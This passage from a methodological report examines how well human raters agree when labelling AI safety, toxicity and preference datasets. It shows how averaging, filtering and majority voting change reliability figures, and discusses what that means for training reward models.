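For three alphas from this section, it gives these estimates:

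| Labels | One rater | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 104 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia attacks | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| TRuST toxicity | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

When alpha is 0.17, it takes about 20 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, so five are too few. For the Wikipedia comments, ten raters give a reliability of 0.89, which fits Wulczyn and colleagues' finding that further raters added little.

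The hate-speech survey offers another check. Ross and colleagues calculated the share of people in each group who called each tweet hate speech, and the two groups' shares correlated at 0.895. The formula implies a correlation between 0.86 and 0.92 for groups of 25 and 31 people with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, if both groups were judging the same thing. The two groups ranked the tweets in much the same order even though individuals disagreed a great deal.

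These estimates are approximate. The formula applies to averages of numerical ratings, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes, so the 0.96 for DICES-350 is best read as the reliability of the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe. A majority vote is less dependable when that share is close to half, because replacing a few raters could reverse it.

The formula also assumes that additional raters resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) applies it to five AI judges and treats the result as an upper bound, because models from different companies are not really interchangeable. Ross and colleagues added that averaging does not make the original labels more reliable. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting separate reliability figures for the labelling process and the averaged data.

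### Stable averages that experts dispute

If Aroyo and colleagues had recruited another 104 raters in the same way, they would probably have obtained nearly the same averages, but that would not have made the averages right. In-house trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, with one expert choosing each label and a panel of five checking it. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent of all conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd majority chose "safe", and in 4 percent it was the reverse.

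The expert labels are not necessarily correct. These experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have applied company policy more strictly than the public would. They may also have recognised harms that untrained readers overlook. Neither alpha nor more labels from the same crowd can show which explanation is right.

Majority voting may account for part of the gap. If 45 of 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, the majority label is "safe", which hides how many raters disagreed. Developers can keep this information by training on the share of raters who call a conversation unsafe. Wulczyn and colleagues trained on rater shares for Wikipedia comments and found that it helped even in predicting the majority label. Their best model's score on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates attacks from other comments rose from 95.90 to 96.59 out of 100.

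The majority label also depends on who the raters are. When Prabhakaran and colleagues compared each group's most popular labels, alpha was 0.800 between men and women but only 0.552 between White raters and everyone else. The second result remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. White raters were the largest racial group, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the low value. Averaging removes individual errors but not lasting differences of opinion between groups, so a pool with a different racial mix might have given some conversations a different label.

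High agreement can also hide a faulty rating scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate comments for hate speech. The models' alpha was 0.758 on the question about violence, but they did not use the five answer options in a sensible order, because a comment did not consistently have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree".

### Agreement figures by language

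For many languages, nobody has published an agreement value to interpret. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (August 2026) audited resources for training and testing AI safety in Hausa, Swahili and French. They reported on 25 single-language parts of datasets, and only six had a published figure for agreement among human raters in that language.

| Dataset | Language | Agreement |
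|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | Hausa | Kappa 0.75 |
| AfriSenti | Hausa | Kappa 0.66 |
| AfriHate | Swahili | Kappa 0.55 |
| Political hate speech | Swahili | Kappa 0.435, later 0.552 |
| XTREMESPEECH | Swahili | Kappa 0.13 |
| PolyGuard | French | Alpha about 0.47 |

Only the French figure is an alpha. Both Hausa figures use a version of kappa that calculates chance agreement as if raters used every label equally often. Rare labels don't lower this kappa as they do alpha, so the Hausa figures may be higher than alpha would be for the same labels. The AfriSenti figure also measures agreement on whether tweets are positive or negative, since that dataset has no harm labels.

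Onuoha and colleagues excluded agreement figures for whole multilingual collections, which can hide low agreement in one part of the data, and figures for agreement between humans and an AI judge. They acknowledge that some researchers have a good reason to collect few labels per item, because every additional rater has to read abusive material. This burden is heaviest in languages with few available raters, and data in those languages then goes unchecked.

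They attribute low agreement more to the categories than to the raters. The 0.13 for XTREMESPEECH came from local fact-checkers in Kenya, who sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech under a scheme designed for comparing countries. Agreement was higher where people from the language community had designed the categories. Their explanation is plausible, but the six agreement figures come from different tasks and use different coefficients, so they are weak evidence for it. A stronger test would have the same raters label the same passages under both kinds of scheme.

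## Agreement on preference labels used to train AI systems

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 170,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each with one rater's choice of the better answer. Developers have used it to train more than 156 models. Two groups of researchers have since had people label samples from it, and one calculated an alpha of 0.25 and the other 0.85.

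The lower figure comes from de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They paid 300 people online to choose the more helpful answer in 1,000 of the pairs, with three people judging each pair. The higher figure comes from Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, and measures agreement on a different task. Five researchers independently sorted the same 200 examples by the human value each expressed, using categories such as "information seeking" and "duty and accountability".

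The text came from the same dataset, so the gap must come mostly from the question, the instructions and the raters. Raters who name a value apply a list of definitions, whereas raters who choose the more helpful answer must each decide what counts as helpful. Obi and colleagues also held several rounds of discussion and trial labelling before measuring agreement. Their 0.85 shows that one team could apply its own scheme consistently, but outside raters who had only the written definitions might agree less.

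An alpha therefore applies only to a particular task and its raters, not to other labels on the same text. Nobody can calculate alpha for the HH-RLHF labels that developers trained on, because the dataset has only one label per pair. The nearest check is to compare new labels with the original ones. De Langis and colleagues' raters matched the original label 59 percent of the time. In 2022, Bai and colleagues, who built the dataset, reported 63 percent agreement with their own raters.

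### Converting raw agreement into alpha

Preference labels mostly escape the rare-label problem that affects toxicity and safety data. Researchers usually shuffle the order of the two answers, so raters choose the first about as often as the second. Two labels drawn at random then differ half the time, and for a large dataset the formula becomes:

alpha ≈ 1 − (1 − raw agreement) ÷ 0.5 = 2 × raw agreement − 1

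An alpha of 0.25 means that two raters agree about 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they tossed coins. Reaching Krippendorff's minimum of 0.800 would require 90 percent agreement.

*PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) gives enough detail to check the shortcut. Raters compared pairs of recorded sessions in which an AI agent served a customer, and chose the agent that was friendlier, clearer or better at solving the problem. Two three-person panels each judged 75 pairs. The panel was unanimous on 77 of the 150 pairs, so all three pairings of raters agreed. It split two to one on the other 73, so one pairing in three agreed. Raw agreement is (77 × 3 + 73 × 1) ÷ (150 × 3) = 304 ÷ 450, or 67.6 percent. The shortcut gives 0.351, and the published alpha is 0.350.

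Two other studies found slightly higher agreement. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts judging each pair. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) had 46 contractors grade search results from 0 to 4, then used each person's grades to work out which of two result lists that person preferred.

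| Study | Raw agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 | Published coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 67.6% | 0.35 | Alpha 0.350 |
| Lv and colleagues | 71.4% | 0.43 | Fleiss' kappa 0.428 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 72.1% | 0.44 | Fleiss' kappa 0.421 |

For datasets of this size, Fleiss' kappa is nearly the same as alpha, so all three values fall well short of 0.667. The raters weren't necessarily careless. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports beforehand and kept only the two best for each question, because close comparisons are more useful for training a model. The same experts would have agreed more often if one report in each pair had been obviously bad. Agreement also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.503 for law and 0.348 for the arts.

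In Schmidt and colleagues' data, agreement depended heavily on the type of label. Alpha for a single person's grade was 0.571, and the reliability of a panel's average grade was 0.802, almost exactly what the averaging formula predicts for three raters. When the researchers converted the same grades into a choice between two lists, kappa was only 0.421, probably because small differences in grades can decide which list is chosen.

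### Agreement before and after filtering

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, openly available collections of human preferences, have much higher published agreement. Their coefficient is Cohen's kappa with disagreements weighted by squared distance, so a mismatch between "slightly better" and "better" lowers it only slightly.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 people rate answers from 0 to 4. They say they preferred Cohen's kappa to alpha because, with so many raters, few had labelled the same sets of items. This is an odd reason, since alpha suits data of this kind and Cohen's kappa was designed for a fixed pair of raters. The choice probably affected the measured agreement much less than filtering the data did, since weighted kappa and interval alpha are usually close.

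| Stage | Weighted kappa for helpfulness |
|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 |
| After clearer guidelines, removal of raters who often disagreed with others, and keeping only the three closest labels per item | 0.706 |
| After dropping items on which the remaining raters still differed by more than two points | 0.791 |

The clearer guidelines may have made people more consistent. The other steps raised kappa by removing disagreement from the data, and by the end the team and its contractor had deleted about half the labels.

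Keeping only the closest labels can produce high agreement even when the labels are random. Suppose five people choose between two answers by tossing coins. At least three of them will always choose the same answer, so the three closest labels always match, and alpha for the filtered data is 1. Filtering also inflated agreement in *HelpSteer2*, but much less, because its scale had five points and items got extra raters only when the first three disagreed strongly.

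Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered the next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, in a similar way. They report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people, and credit the filtering for part of it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, instead used individual raters' labels and got 0.389 for *HelpSteer2* and 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. Filtering does not explain the whole gap, because they inferred preferences in *HelpSteer2* by subtracting one answer's score from the other's, which adds the errors of both scores. The 0.890 measures how closely the labels left after filtering match, so agreement before filtering is a better guide to how often new raters would make the same choice.

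### Whether agreement caps a model's accuracy

Lv and colleagues used their labels to train a model that writes marking criteria for research reports. In 65.68 percent of test pairs, an AI judge applying these criteria gave the higher score to the report that most experts preferred. The researchers call the experts' 71.4 percent agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs.

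The bound doesn't hold in general. For example, suppose 80 percent of raters favour one answer on every pair. Two raters agree when both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A model that always predicts the majority's favourite never takes the minority side, so it matches 80 percent of individual labels, more than a second human would.

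The model scores even higher when the test labels are majority votes, as they were here. Three raters drawn from this population would produce a majority for the favoured answer 89.6 percent of the time, so the model would match that share of the labels.

For the research reports, the true ceiling depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs:

- If every pair divides experts about 83 to 17, two experts agree 71.4 percent of the time, and a perfect model would match about 92 percent of three-person majority votes.
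- If experts all agree on 43 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two experts again agree 71.4 percent of the time, but no model could be expected to match more than 71.4 percent of the votes.

Three labels per pair aren't enough to tell these cases apart, because both would produce unanimous panels 57 percent of the time. If the experts are interchangeable, the published 71.4 percent is therefore the lowest possible ceiling. The model may have been 6 or 26 points below the true ceiling, so its errors don't show that the remaining pairs were ambiguous.

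For the customer-service data, Chang and colleagues instructed the AI agent to behave better in one session of each pair than in the other, so each pair had a label before any human saw it. These labels matched the human majority on 73.3 percent of the 150 pairs, while two humans agreed with each other on only 67.6 percent. After two AI judges removed pairs with no visible difference in the intended direction, the labels matched the majority on 84.6 percent of the remaining 104. Human agreement on those pairs, estimated from the published alpha of 0.383, was still only about 69 percent.

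### Random error and lasting disagreement

Two very different populations of raters can produce an alpha of 0.36. In the first, all raters would prefer the same answer on reflection, but each errs at random 20 percent of the time. In the second, no one errs, but on every pair 80 percent of raters firmly prefer one answer and 20 percent the other.

| | Random errors | Lasting 80/20 split |
|---|---|---|
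| Two raters agree | 68% | 68% |
| Alpha | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One rater makes the same choice on a later day | 68% | 100% |
| Majority of 11 raters chooses the more popular answer | 99% | 99% |
| People whose settled preference that answer contradicts | None | 20% |

Adding raters solves the problem in the first population. In the second, it only makes it more certain that the final label will reflect the majority's preference and leave out the minority's. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues removed raters who often disagreed with others. This gets rid of careless raters in the first population but may get rid of a minority in the second. They acknowledge that differences can come from individual preferences as well as from misunderstanding.

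Researchers can tell the two apart by checking whether raters give the same answers when they label the same items again, provided that the raters don't remember their earlier answers. If the same people are always in the minority, researchers can also find them by checking which raters tend to agree with one another. This requires raters to have many items in common, which they rarely do in large crowdsourced datasets.

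A third possibility is that raters interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean supportive. The repeat test would not detect this, because both would make the same choices again. Their labels would look like a lasting difference of opinion even if they agreed about which answer was more informative. A clearer question would fix the problem. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends interviewing raters, among other methods, to detect it.

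Some evidence suggests that indecision contributes to disagreement. In de Langis and colleagues' study, participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, which let the researchers track what they read. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds per word) and went back and forth between the two answers more often. People with settled opposing tastes would have less reason to hesitate, though the differences were small.

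Uncertainty evidently accounts for some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. On the 41 customer-service pairs where all three raters said they were certain, alpha was 0.545, compared with 0.270 on the rest. An alpha of 0.545 still means that two raters who both felt certain chose opposite sides on roughly 23 percent of those pairs.

### How often raters repeat their choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a direct test of whether participants repeat their own judgments. Its 87 participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, along with personal details for the assistant to remember, then compared an answer that used those details with one that did not. Alpha is of no use here because nobody else can say which answer a particular user would rather receive, so the natural check is whether each user makes the same choice again.

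Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The total happens to equal the figure for random errors in the earlier table, but other preference data may not behave the same way. The margin of error for 75 judgements is at least 10 percentage points either way, and it is wider in practice because only ten people made them. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie. The researchers tested their reward model only on strong preferences because of the gap between strong and slight ones. That is sensible, although a gap this large could easily occur by chance in so small a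 sample.

Their reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences, close to the 73.9 percent repeat agreement, but it may still have had room to improve. If people choose one answer 85 percent of the time, they make the same choice twice only about 74 percent of the time, yet a model could match 85 percent of their choices by always predicting that answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability in individual raters' scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot answers from 1 to 100, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers judged equivalent,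 a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71 percent of cases and by more than 30 points in 17 percent.

Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. Averaging over more raters would not correct this bias if the mix of raters stayed the same.

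This result calls for caution because PluriHarms had no one rate the same request twice. It measured inconsistency on similar requests, some of which differed in ways that justified different ratings. The scale may also produce part of the link, since someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the remaining raters were right.

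### Effects on reward models and chatbots

A reward model usually learns from the difference between two answers' scores. A difference of 0 predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time, and a difference of 1.39 predicts an 80/20 split. If developers train on individual labels, the model should learn a difference of about 1.39 in both populations described above, because random errors and lasting disagreement produce the same labels. Training on majority votes from large panels pushes the scores much further apart, because nearly every label favours the same answer.

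Either way, RLHF then moves the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer, and does so more strongly when the difference in scores is larger. Keeping individual labels preserves information about disagreement in the reward model, but the chatbot may still learn to give everyone the answer that 80 percent prefer. This is harmless if the other 20 percent of labels were mistakes, but if they reflect settled views, developers would need another approach, such as a chatbot that adapts to the user. Developers can also remove contested pairs before training. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues excluded from reward-model training any pair whose average preference rounded to a tie.

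Labels with modest agreement can still be useful. Lv and colleagues took the criteria-writing model that was trained on labels with a kappa of 0.428 and used it to train a system that writes research reports. The system scored 49.3 on DeepResearch Bench, where an AI judge marks the reports, compared with 43.4 when the training criteria came from GPT-5 and 41.8 without this training.

It is harder to say whether higher agreement would have helped more. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B separately on several datasets and used RewardBench to test how often each resulting model scored the better answer higher. The model trained on *HelpSteer2* did so 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.9 percent for HH-RLHF and 66.1 percent for the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. They consider agreement crucial for training, but the datasets also differ in their questions, answers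 and rating scales, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement. They later stopped using RewardBench because top models scored above 95 percent and quirks in its answers could bias the results.

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves reward models. Whether any improvement would carry over to the chatbot is even less certain. None of these studies trained otherwise identical chatbots on more and less reliable labels for the same answers and compared their behavior. A low alpha on preference data is a reason to run that experiment, but we can't use it to predict the result.
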